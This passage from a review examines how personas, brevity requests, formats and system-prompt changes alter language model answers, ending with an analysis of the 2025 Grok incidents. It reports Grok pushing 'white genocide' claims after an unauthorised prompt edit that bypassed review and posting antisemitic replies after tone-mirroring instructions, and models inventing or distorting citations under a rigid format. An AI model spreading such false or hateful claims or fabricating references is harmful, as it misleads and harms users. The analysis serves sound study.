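These results concern the pattern of gains. The persona effects themselves transferred somewhat better between models. When Zhou and colleagues predicted one model's effects directly from another's, the predictions typically accounted for 47 per cent of the squared effects, compared with 62 to 79 per cent when they scaled up the model's own effects from before training. Much of a persona's effect therefore seems to be common to different models, but not enough for a test on one model to replace a test on another.

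A trait also has much less influence when the persona is long. In most of the base models, a trait added to a full profile had only 2 to 10 per cent of the effect it had on its own, so testing traits one at a time is a poor way to predict their effect in a biography like Linnea's. The study asked only two-option questions, so it doesn't show whether an effect on opinions would also appear in code or essays.

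### A surgical chair who almost always operates

A persona can also make a model more consistent, which is easy to mistake for reliability. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department in which seven AI agents discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They generated the agents' reports on each case once and reused them word for word, changing only the prompts of the chair, who makes the decision, and the deputy. The chair had either no persona or a consultative, autocratic or avoidant one, and decided each case three times.

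| Chair | Operate now | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column shows how often three runs would agree if the chair ignored the case and drew each decision at random in its usual proportions. For the autocratic chair, which ordered more tests in the remaining 7 per cent of runs, this is 0.93³ + 0.07³, or about 0.81. So nearly all of its consistency comes from giving almost every patient the same answer. Neither the autocratic nor the avoidant persona raised agreement corrected for chance.

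"Bias" here means a shift away from the decisions of the chair without a persona, as the study has no correct answers to compare with. Surgery remained the plan in at least 88 per cent of decisions under every chair, so the personas mostly changed its timing. This could matter in cases like that of a 75-year-old man who had trouble walking, and whose records pointed to both a compressed spinal cord and excess fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation each time and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, surgeons did that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

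Part of the shift was requested. The autocratic prompt instructed the chair to rule quickly, and the avoidant prompt instructed it to seek further evidence and prefer not to operate. Even so, the avoidant chair chose treatment without surgery in only 3 per cent of runs and ordered more tests in 95 per cent.

Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of prompts that described only personality, without mentioning surgery, tests or the patient's family. With these prompts, the autocratic chair operated at once in 77.5 per cent of runs and the avoidant chair in 15 per cent. This preserved 57 per cent of the autocratic chair's original shift and 76 per cent of the avoidant chair's. Some other behaviours largely disappeared. The avoidant chair involved the family in 78 per cent of decisions under explicit rules, but in only 7.5 per cent with personality alone. The autocratic chair included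 a fallback in only 40 per cent of its plans under explicit rules, but in all of them with personality alone.

### A persona as evidence about who is speaking

Neither Linnea's biography nor the personality prompts mentioned the behaviour they produced. One explanation is that the model treats a persona as evidence about which character is speaking and predicts what that character would do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out this idea at Anthropic, building on earlier work by others. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many kinds of character because it has to predict text by and about them. Post-training then makes one character, the helpful Assistant, the usual speaker. The formal statement of the persona selection model describes the result as a probability distribution over versions of the Assistant, which the prompt can shift further.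 In symbols:

```
P(reply | prompt)  =  Σ P(character | prompt) · P(reply | character, prompt)     (sum over characters)
```

Suppose a prompt makes two characters equally likely: a human librarian who declines to program 40 per cent of the time, and an AI with a librarian's manner that never declines. Then 20 per cent of replies will contain no code, which is the rate for Opus. A model that always plays the AI will always write the code, as GPT-5.5 did. But a one-in-four chance of a librarian who declines 80 per cent of the time would also give 20 per cent, so the refusal rate alone can't establish how likely each character was. Predicting refusals in advance requires a separate measure of how far the model has moved from its usual character.

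Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a candidate for such a measure. They had three open models play 275 roles, recorded the models' internal activity and looked for the main direction in which it differed between roles. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to consultants and reviewers, with the default Assistant near the consultant end. The direction also appeared in base models, where it favoured helpful human types such as therapists and consultants.

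Shifting the models' internal activity along this axis changed how fully they took on a role. When Qwen 3 32B was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. Shifted away from the Assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the shifted model called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. One would expect a model that fills in a character to invent such details, and the experiment shows that its position on the axis helps cause them.

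The character matters as well as its distance from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues assigned Qwen a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen complied more often as a demon. The researchers also held a model's activity within its normal range, which cut harmful replies to prompts with malicious personas by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four ability tests. Applying the same intervention to a model that declines to code when playing a librarian would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the refusals should become rarer.

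### Where the explanation fits

This account fits the librarian example and the order of the education levels well. It also explains why expert personas help so little, since a character can't know more than the model that simulates it. The fading of single traits in long profiles makes sense too, because one more fact about a well-described person is weak evidence. But the length of the prompt could also cause the fading, and Zhou and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

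The personality prompts for the surgical chair had mixed results. One of them described the autocratic chair as inclined to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. With this prompt, the model left 50 per cent of warning signs unaddressed, the same share as without a persona, although a model that simply played the character should have overlooked more. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress behaviour that breaks medical norms. Under the persona selection model, this would mean that the Assistant is still part of the mixture, which is plausible but was not predicted beforehand.

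Names and favourite colours fit this explanation worst, because liking green doesn't indicate how well someone does algebra. Perhaps any such detail suggests an ordinary human, who makes more mistakes than an AI. In that case, all names should lower accuracy by similar amounts, and adding "You are an AI model" should remove most of the loss. If the losses instead come from a general sensitivity to wording, they should vary from name to name and remain after that sentence is added. Semantic leakage, covered in the previous section, could also explain the losses, since it occurred even when the irrelevant detail was about someone else.

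Marks and colleagues attribute some odd behaviour to a model simulating the Assistant badly, and they don't claim that the character explains everything a model does. Both qualifications are reasonable, but they make the account hard to refute with results like these.

### Small averages and large differences between models

Other researchers doubt that personas do much. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. A second model scored the answers from 1 to 5. They averaged 4.39 without a role and between 4.35 and 4.38 with one. Bai and colleagues also cite a study in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language in a simulated tumour board but not its decisions.

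But an average can hide changes that cancel out. With the best method of choosing a role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Roles helped most with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology. Answers given without a role did better when the user wanted a concept explained.

The influence of a persona varies between models. *ANIMASK* (2026) found that characters in simulated stories chose differently with and without a written persona at about one decision in four. At those points, the persona determined the action 54 to 68 per cent of the time with five models, but only 36 per cent with Gemini.

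In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and ran them on eight models with and without that role. With the role, the score for depth of expertise rose by 18 to 20 points out of 100 in four Qwen3.5 models and by 8 in GPT-5.4, but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. All eight models became worse at following explicit instructions, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Their success rate, checked by a program, fell by 17 points in Sonnet, the smallest loss, and by up to 30 in the others. Playing the character may have competed with the instructions, since few cardiologists would write a clinical guideline without commas.

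## Asking for short answers or a fixed format

A user who asks for two sentences, or a developer who asks for JSON (a text format that programs can read), usually wants to change only the form of the answer. Either request can also change whether the answer is correct. This effect varies widely between models and tasks, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the way they score answers.

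### Short answers to false questions

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions taken from satirical articles, as if the questions were serious. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. The paper's example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the Italian and French leaders.

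About half of the prompts were neutral, and the rest asked for brevity, for example by telling the model to answer "in a few words". The researchers used four wordings of each kind so that the result would not depend on one phrase. Three of the tested models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) also judged by vote whether each reply had presented satire as fact. Eleven of the 17 models did detectably worse when the prompt asked for brevity, with drops of up to 20 per cent.

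| Developer | Detectably worse when brief | No detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | – |
| DeepSeek | V3, March 2025 version | V3, original version |
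| xAI | Grok 2 | – |
| Alibaba | – | Qwen 2.5 Max |

The models in the last column may still be affected. Each model gave about 440 answers of each kind, so the test could easily miss a real difference of five or six points. A model that already repeats most of the satire also has little accuracy to lose.

Models that grade answers tend to give longer ones higher scores, which could make brief replies look worse than they are. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore checked 100 verdicts by hand, 50 with the brevity instruction and 50 without, and found three errors in each group. This makes judge bias an unlikely cause of a 20-point drop. But with samples this small, the two error rates could still differ by as much as nine points, so the check does less to rule out bias for models with small drops.

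The study also tested whether models give in to a user who sounds sure of a false claim. Ten did, but they were often not the models that did worse when asked to be brief. Brevity hurt the three Claude models, which showed no detectable response to the user's confidence, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max gave in to confident users but showed no detectable effect from brevity. The brevity effect is therefore probably not just deference to the user, although the two tests used different questions.

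### Does a correction need room?

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a request for brevity leaves too little room for the nuance or justification that a model needs to reject a false claim. "Italy" is a complete answer to the question about elite units, whereas a correction has to say that the premise is false and usually explain why. However, a correction can also be short, since "No country has such a plan" is only six words.

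Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) test this explanation better in *Knowing but Not Correcting*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests with a false premise and reviewed each by hand. One example is a request to describe the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, when the car actually reached customers in 2012. The researchers then added ordinary task instructions one at a time. The table shows the percentage of answers that went along with the premise, with or without a hedge.

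| Added to the request | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| A request to be brief | 4.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| A length limit | 10.3 | 20.7 | 14.7 | 25.7 |
| An output format | 14.3 | 25.5 | 28.0 | 24.4 |
| A full set of task instructions | 35.3 | 58.3 | 54.3 | 62.0 |

A plain request to be brief made little difference to three of these models, all newer than the ones in *Phare*. A length limit had a larger effect, and so did an output format, even though a format doesn't reduce the room for a correction. With a format, many answers hedged but did not correct the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the false premise in at most 1 per cent of answers when any of these three instructions was added on its own.

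Lack of room does not seem to be the main problem for every model, since two did worse with a generous word limit than with a tight one. Chen and colleagues tried limits from 50 to 3,000 words, in prompts that also discouraged extra comments. Gemini 3 Flash treated the false premise as fact in 15 per cent of answers without a limit, 29 per cent with a limit of 50 words and 40 per cent with a limit of 3,000. DeepSeek's figures were 30, 33 and 42 per cent. Lack of room fits the results for GPT-5.1 and Grok better, since their rates were much lower at 3,000 words than at 50. Gemini and DeepSeek may treat a stated length as a target, which commits them to writing at length about something that never happened.

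A further experiment tested Qwen3.5-9B on 134 premises that the model corrected when they stood alone but accepted when they came with task instructions. The researchers shifted the model's internal activity in a direction associated with correcting errors. It then corrected 58 per cent of the premises under the same prompts, including any length limits, so those prompts evidently left room for a correction. The shift also lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 78 to 61 per cent. Telling the model to check the facts recovered 20.5 per cent of the corrections without such a drop in score.

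### Problems where short answers score better

Brevity seems to help on some problems. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 problems to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of them, the small models did better on average than the large ones. Hakim gave these 115 problems again to three small and four large models, with a limit of 50 words for maths problems and 10 for reading comprehension.

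| Models | No limit | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Large (32 to 405 billion parameters) | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Small (2 to 3 billion parameters) | 84.4% | 81.3% |

Hakim's explanation is that large models elaborate too much and introduce errors. The limit cut their median answer from 197 tokens to 78. But Hakim had picked these problems because large models did badly on them. Some of those failures were due to chance, so almost any new prompt would raise the large models' score and, for the same reason, slightly lower the small models' score. Testing a neutral rewording of the same 115 problems would show how much of the 26-point gain is due to brevity.

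Even if the 26-point gain is accurate, it applies to only 7.7 per cent of the problems, so it would raise overall accuracy by only 2 points. The effect also depended on the task. When asked for short answers, the large models went from 13 points behind to nearly 8 points ahead on the selected maths problems, but stayed about 24 points behind on yes-or-no questions about a passage. These results don't contradict *Phare*, because a maths problem with a sound premise needs no correction.

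Brief answers can also score better because they cover less. Systems that look up documents before answering are often scored on faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from the same documents under three instructions.

| Instruction | Average tokens | Faithfulness | Adjusted for length |
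|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Answer in detail with supporting facts | 249 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Short answers scored 0.18 higher than detailed ones, but detailed answers scored higher after an adjustment for length. Levy and colleagues conclude that the short answers had scored higher because they made fewer claims for the judge to reject. But if every claim were equally likely to have support, making fewer claims would not change the share of supported claims on average, so the additional claims in the detailed answers must have been less likely to have support.

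Assuming the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the documents supported about 61 per cent of the additional claims in the detailed answers, compared with 82 per cent of the claims in the short ones. The detailed answers would then contain nearly five times as many supported claims as the short answers and about twelve times as many unsupported ones. Which kind of answer is better depends on whether the reader can check the claims.

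The adjustment is uncertain because the effects of length and instruction are hard to separate when one instruction produces answers six times as long as another. Asking for one sentence also gave a slightly lower score than giving no guidance. Longer answers aren't always less faithful. In another comparison from the same paper, a prompt that asked for a supporting passage for each claim scored 0.77, and a prompt for one concise sentence scored 0.61.

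### JSON and reasoning

A developer can request a format in the prompt, enforce it while the model writes, or do both. Enforcement, or constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the others.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, review an early dispute about whether requiring a fixed format makes models less accurate. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models lost accuracy when they had to reason inside a format such as JSON. The company dottxt, which makes software for constrained decoding, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because the prompts with and without the required format were not equivalent. Later studies have tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

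In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute most of the loss in accuracy to the request for a format. They compared free-form answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on maths problems, science questions and logic puzzles. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
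|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six open models in the study, 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a detectable effect, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it. On average, the request did not lower the scores of the three newer commercial models, which suggests that the loss depends on a model's training and is not inherent in structured output. GPT-5.4 nano's heavy losses under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. Enforced XML, for instance, lowered its maths score by 59 points.

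The change in average accuracy understates how many individual answers change. About 24 per cent of the answers that were correct in free form became wrong when the prompt requested a format, but average accuracy in the open models fell by only about 4 points, so many wrong answers must have become right. Some of these changes would probably also occur if the models answered the same prompt twice.

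Asking Qwen3 32B for LaTeX also lowered its score on open-ended writing tasks from 56.7 to 49.9. Removing the markup before judging did not bring the score back up, and letting the model reason privately first didn't help. The score dropped by only half a point when the model wrote without a required format and then converted the text to LaTeX in a second step.

### What enforcement does to the distribution

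Enforcing a format can itself cause excess change, because the software blocks tokens one at a time without looking ahead. Suppose a model uses two openings equally often, and the first leads to valid JSON 10 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. One in ten of the model's valid answers then has the first opening, and the smallest change that makes every answer valid would preserve that share. But the software allows both openings and then forces a valid ending, so half of the answers have the first opening. This is an excess of 0.74 bits, as defined in the first section.

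Nguyen and colleagues prove that enforcement nevertheless can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. They hold the model's reasoning fixed and consider only the final answer. If Z1, Z2 and so on are the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step towards the correct answer, then

```
P(correct, enforced)  =  P(correct, not enforced) / (Z1 · Z2 · … · ZT)
```

Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability. For example, suppose a model gives the correct answer in valid JSON 60 per cent of the time, a wrong answer in valid JSON 20 per cent of the time, and plain prose the other 20 per cent. If the software blocks the prose at the first token, Z1 is 0.8, and the probability of a correct answer in valid JSON rises to 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent.

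The proof assumes that the correct answer fits the format and that a correct answer outside the format counts as wrong. If all of the prose answers in the example were correct, a human reader would have accepted 80 per cent of the original answers, so enforcing the format makes the results worse for that reader. A program that can read only JSON would have accepted 60 per cent, so enforcement improves the results for the program. The proof also doesn't cover reasoning inside the format, where Nguyen and colleagues say the effect can be positive or negative.

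One study tested format enforcement on a puzzle about the last letters of a list of names. Six Qwen models reasoned freely, and another model then extracted the answer. Enforcing the form of the extracted answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. But the constraints also used information about which answers were possible, so the gain didn't come from the format alone.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports almost the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found. For three open models, the effect of requesting JSON ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing the format then lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) offers a possible reason for such large losses. A small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid format forces these into field names and quoted strings, which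 suit software better than reasoning, so the output can be valid but contain the wrong answer.

All three experiments tested Qwen3 8B. Requesting a format lowered its score by 6.6 points on average in the tests by Lee and colleagues, and enforcing one lowered it by 1.2 points in *Inference for Reasoning Models*. On the letter puzzle, the model scored higher in enforced JSON (78 per cent) than in free text (64 per cent). Because the results vary this much for one model, developers can't rely on a general figure for JSON's effect and need to test their own combination of model, format and task.

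### When every field must have an entry

A format can also leave the model no way to answer honestly. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computing topics. The prompt required JSON with every field filled in, including volume and page numbers, and allowed no explanation. Much of the best-known work on these topics appeared at conferences, so a truthful list would often have had fewer than ten entries.

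With reasoning off or at its minimum, 74.8 per cent of GPT-5.2's entries and 66.0 per cent of Gemini's were real papers that had not appeared in journals. With more reasoning, those rates fell to 13.2 and 26.0 per cent, but the models more often gave false entries that fit the request. They altered the details of real papers in 11 to 13 per cent of entries, such as by listing a conference paper under a journal, and invented another 11 to 12 per cent. A reader would find these errors harder to spot than a conference paper in a list of journal articles.

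Niimi varied the reasoning and kept the format constant, so the study doesn't show that the format caused the false entries. The form also had a confidence field for each entry, where the model could have expressed doubt. Repeating the request with permission to leave fields blank or return a shorter list would show how much the format contributed.

### Spaces, separators and greetings

Changing a prompt's formatting can affect a model's accuracy even when the request stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), in a review of the subject, describes FormatSpread, a method that Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023. FormatSpread varies only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, then measures the gap in accuracy between the best and worst versions of a prompt. The gap reached 76 percentage points for Llama 2 13B. The review also cites a gap of 45 points between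 the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

The gap between the best and worst prompts overstates how much accuracy usually varies with wording or layout, and it tends to grow as researchers try more versions. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 50 per cent and each was tested on a different set of 1,000 questions, the best and worst would typically differ by about 5 points by chance. Chance can't explain gaps of 45 or 76 points, but a user who picks one reasonable layout will usually get accuracy much closer to the average than to either extreme.

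Abel Salinas and Fred Morstatter of the University of Southern California counted how many answers changed when they varied the prompts for 11 classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or toxic comments (Cohen, 2024, *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*). Specifying an output format changed at least 10 per cent of the answers. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of 11,000, and greetings and thanks had similar effects. Offering a tip of up to $1,000 made little difference to accuracy.

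Accuracy was highest when no format was specified, but only by about one percentage point. Ten per cent of 11,000 predictions is 1,100 changed predictions, while one point of accuracy is a net difference of only 110 correct ones. Most of the changes must therefore have cancelled out or replaced one wrong label with another. Someone who needs only the total may not care, but the choice of format matters a good deal to a person whose comment a model labels toxic in one format and harmless in another.

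The researchers suspected that answers on confusing items were the most likely to change. On tasks where human labellers had disagreed, disagreement correlated with change, but too weakly to explain it fully. Salinas also suggested that a greeting might steer a model towards patterns from online forums where greetings are common. "Howdy" would then be a small clue about context, much like the irrelevant words in semantic leakage.

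### Sensitivity or faulty scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?*, a 2025 paper, argues that much of this sensitivity comes from crude scoring. Many tests search a reply for an exact string or compare the probabilities of fixed answers. A model may answer every version of a prompt correctly but write the answer as "B", "(b)" or a full sentence, and a string search may match only one of these. Scores varied much less between prompts when a language model judged the meaning of the replies instead.

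Lee and colleagues ran into this problem in their own study. Their program kept missing correct maths answers inside different kinds of markup, which made formats seem to reduce accuracy more than they did. The measured loss shrank when they switched to a judge model that checked whether answers were mathematically equivalent, but 40 of 48 comparisons on the maths test still showed a detectable loss.

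Other evidence in this section doesn't depend on extracting a short answer. Chen and colleagues had a judge model check each reply against a description of the false claim, and it agreed with human readers on whether the reply corrected the claim in 93.5 per cent of 200 cases. A reply that places a car's launch in the wrong year is wrong in any format. Scoring errors therefore explain some of the measured prompt sensitivity but not all of it, though they may explain much of some of the largest older gaps. Rescoring the original replies with a better judge would show how much, because only the scoring would change.

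Some models from 2025 and 2026 are still sensitive to such changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial models scored higher on average than open models but were similarly sensitive to changes in their input. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models when the researchers altered words or added context, though it was fairly robust to padding around the prompt.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4's reasoning mode by an average of 14.7 points, the largest such drop among the commercial systems tested. The standard mode was about equally accurate on clean text, so reasoning before answering did not protect the model. (Typing errors also shifted the survey answers of older models.) Accuracy fell most on maths problems and least on yes-or-no questions, perhaps partly because guessing gets half of those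 right. An error in a maths problem can also destroy information, for example by changing a number, so that a different answer may be correct. Using only errors that leave words recognisable to a reader would measure sensitivity more fairly.

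## Product instructions that changed unrelated answers: Grok and ChatGPT

The experiments in earlier sections compared answers with and without an instruction. Companies usually change a product's system prompt for everyone at once, so no group of users keeps the old version for comparison. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, twice caused public outrage after changes to its instructions. In 2026, OpenAI traced increasing mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a personality that users could select.

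### South Africa in answers about baseball

Users of the social network X can tag Grok in a post to ask it a question, and it replies in public. On 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in many of its replies, whatever the question. Musk had amplified this claim about attacks on white farmers, but there is no evidence that the country has sponsored or organised such killings. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok replied about South Africa and never mentioned baseball. It gave similar replies to questions about Medicaid, the new pope and how often HBO had changed its name.

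xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat quotes in full, came the next day. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt that told it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to have a team watch the bot's answers around the clock.

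xAI did not release the altered text. According to The Decoder, Grok wrote in several replies that it had instructions to treat the claim as real, but chatbots can invent details about their own prompts. *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, an article by computer scientists in The News Minute, gives better evidence. It reports that independent researchers got similar replies by putting a comparable instruction before their prompts. Their instruction was to always regard the claims as true and to cite chants such as "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. An instruction of this kind is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, even though xAI's exact wording is unknown.

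A system prompt accompanies every question, so the model receives an instruction about South Africa even when somebody asks about baseball. Semantic leakage, covered in an earlier section, arises under the same conditions. Whether the baseball reply was a side effect depends on the missing text. It was a side effect if the instruction covered only questions about South Africa, but if Grok was instructed to raise the subject every time, it was doing as instructed. Even the researchers' version is ambiguous, because its order to cite chants has no condition and could apply to any answer.

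Grok seems to have raised the topic more reliably than it endorsed the claim. The baseball reply called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had called it "imagined". If the prompt told Grok to accept the claim as true, this reply did not follow that instruction well.

An earlier change to Grok's instructions was narrower. In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instruction without Musk's involvement, and the company reversed it. This instruction changed the answer to the question it was about, so the change was a requested one, even if the request was objectionable.

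### Two sets of instructions in July

The July incident involved two sets of instructions that are easy to confuse because both mention political correctness. One was in the system prompt that xAI published on GitHub. The other was older text that xAI said a code update had restored by mistake.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI adds new lines to the published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 PM Pacific time | A code update restores the older instructions |
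| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic messages; xAI deletes one of the published lines and stops the bot's replies |
| 9 July | xAI replaces Grok 3 with Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and blames the older instructions |
| 15 July | The deleted line returns to the published prompt |

The published line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Another new line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) was still reporting complaints about a political slant.

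NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game, repeated stereotypes about Jewish surnames and said Adolf Hitler was the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate". Some users had goaded it into such statements. Grok's text replies appeared to stop on the afternoon of 8 July, and xAI announced a measure to block hate speech before Grok posts.

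Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's later explanation at length. The update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 PM on 8 July and fits the time when the replies stopped. xAI says it ran ablations, tests in which developers remove parts of a system to see what each part does, and found three lines responsible:

- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
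- Another told it to understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them.
- The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging".

According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, and set aside its core values to give an engaging reply. The company removed the old code, reorganised the surrounding system and published the new system prompt.

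None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but literally following the instruction to reflect a post's tone means writing hateful replies in a hateful thread. xAI presumably had ordinary threads in mind, so its wording also covered replies it didn't want. Musk's comment that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" fits this reading. Engadget also reports that Grok posted Nazi references without any prompting, which imitation explains less well. The other two lines may have contributed to those posts by suggesting a certain kind of human poster, consistent with the persona explanation in an earlier section.

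### Did the published line cause it?

Before xAI gave its explanation, observers suspected the published line. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the prompt changes appeared to have encouraged toxic content.

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, was more doubtful. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he argues that a change in training would explain the posts better than one line in a system prompt. He would expect a company to prevent hate speech through post-training or a separate filter, and said that relying on a prompt alone would be like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. xAI had not yet mentioned the older lines, so Messing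 was judging only the published one, but his argument applies to them too. His expectation is reasonable as engineering advice, but xAI may not have had such protection. It announced a new block on hate speech that same day, which suggests that its earlier safeguards were weak.

The timing slightly supports xAI's account. The published line had been in the prompt for about a day when the older instructions returned, and the outburst that forced xAI to act came after that. But once users discover that a bot will praise Hitler, they soon ask it to do so again, so a surge of such replies can come well after the change that made them possible.

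Determining the cause would require running the same threads many times with and without each line of the instructions and counting the offensive replies. The incident alone can't show the cause, because two sets of instructions changed within about two days while trolls were changing the threads Grok was reading. Within a few days, xAI also deleted the published line, took the bot offline, added a block on hate speech, and replaced the code and the model. Any of these steps could have ended the posts. xAI's ablations are the right kind of test, but its statement gives no counts, and outsiders did not have the code that fed X posts to Grok.

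Even a good ablation can mislead when two instructions strengthen each other. In a hypothetical example, offensive posts per 100,000 replies might look like this:

| | Without older lines | With older lines |
|---|---|---|
| Without published line | 1 | 10 |
| With published line | 2 | 100 |

Deleting the older lines cuts the rate from 100 to 2, so they seem to account for 98 per cent of the problem. Deleting the published line instead cuts it to 10, so that line seems to account for 90 per cent. Both results are correct, so there is no answer to which instruction was really to blame. If the two sets of instructions were active together on 8 July, the published line could have mattered a great deal even if xAI's three lines were "operative".

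The New York Times ran the closest thing to a controlled test, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using system prompts xAI had used at different times. By the 11 July version, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

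This works like a split-ballot experiment and shows that xAI's prompts could shift political answers. xAI probably wanted much of that shift, but one answer showed a likely side effect. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it had the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. NPR notes that right-wing political violence has been more frequent and deadlier. The published line had asked for well-substantiated claims, so a less accurate answer went against that instruction. The test did not include the hateful threads of 8 July, so it can't show which instructions led to the antisemitic posts.

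The published line returned on 15 July, in the prompt for Grok 4, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. By then xAI had also changed the model and the code around it, so a second outburst, or the lack of one, would be weak evidence of the line's effect in Grok 3.

### A length limit in a coding tool

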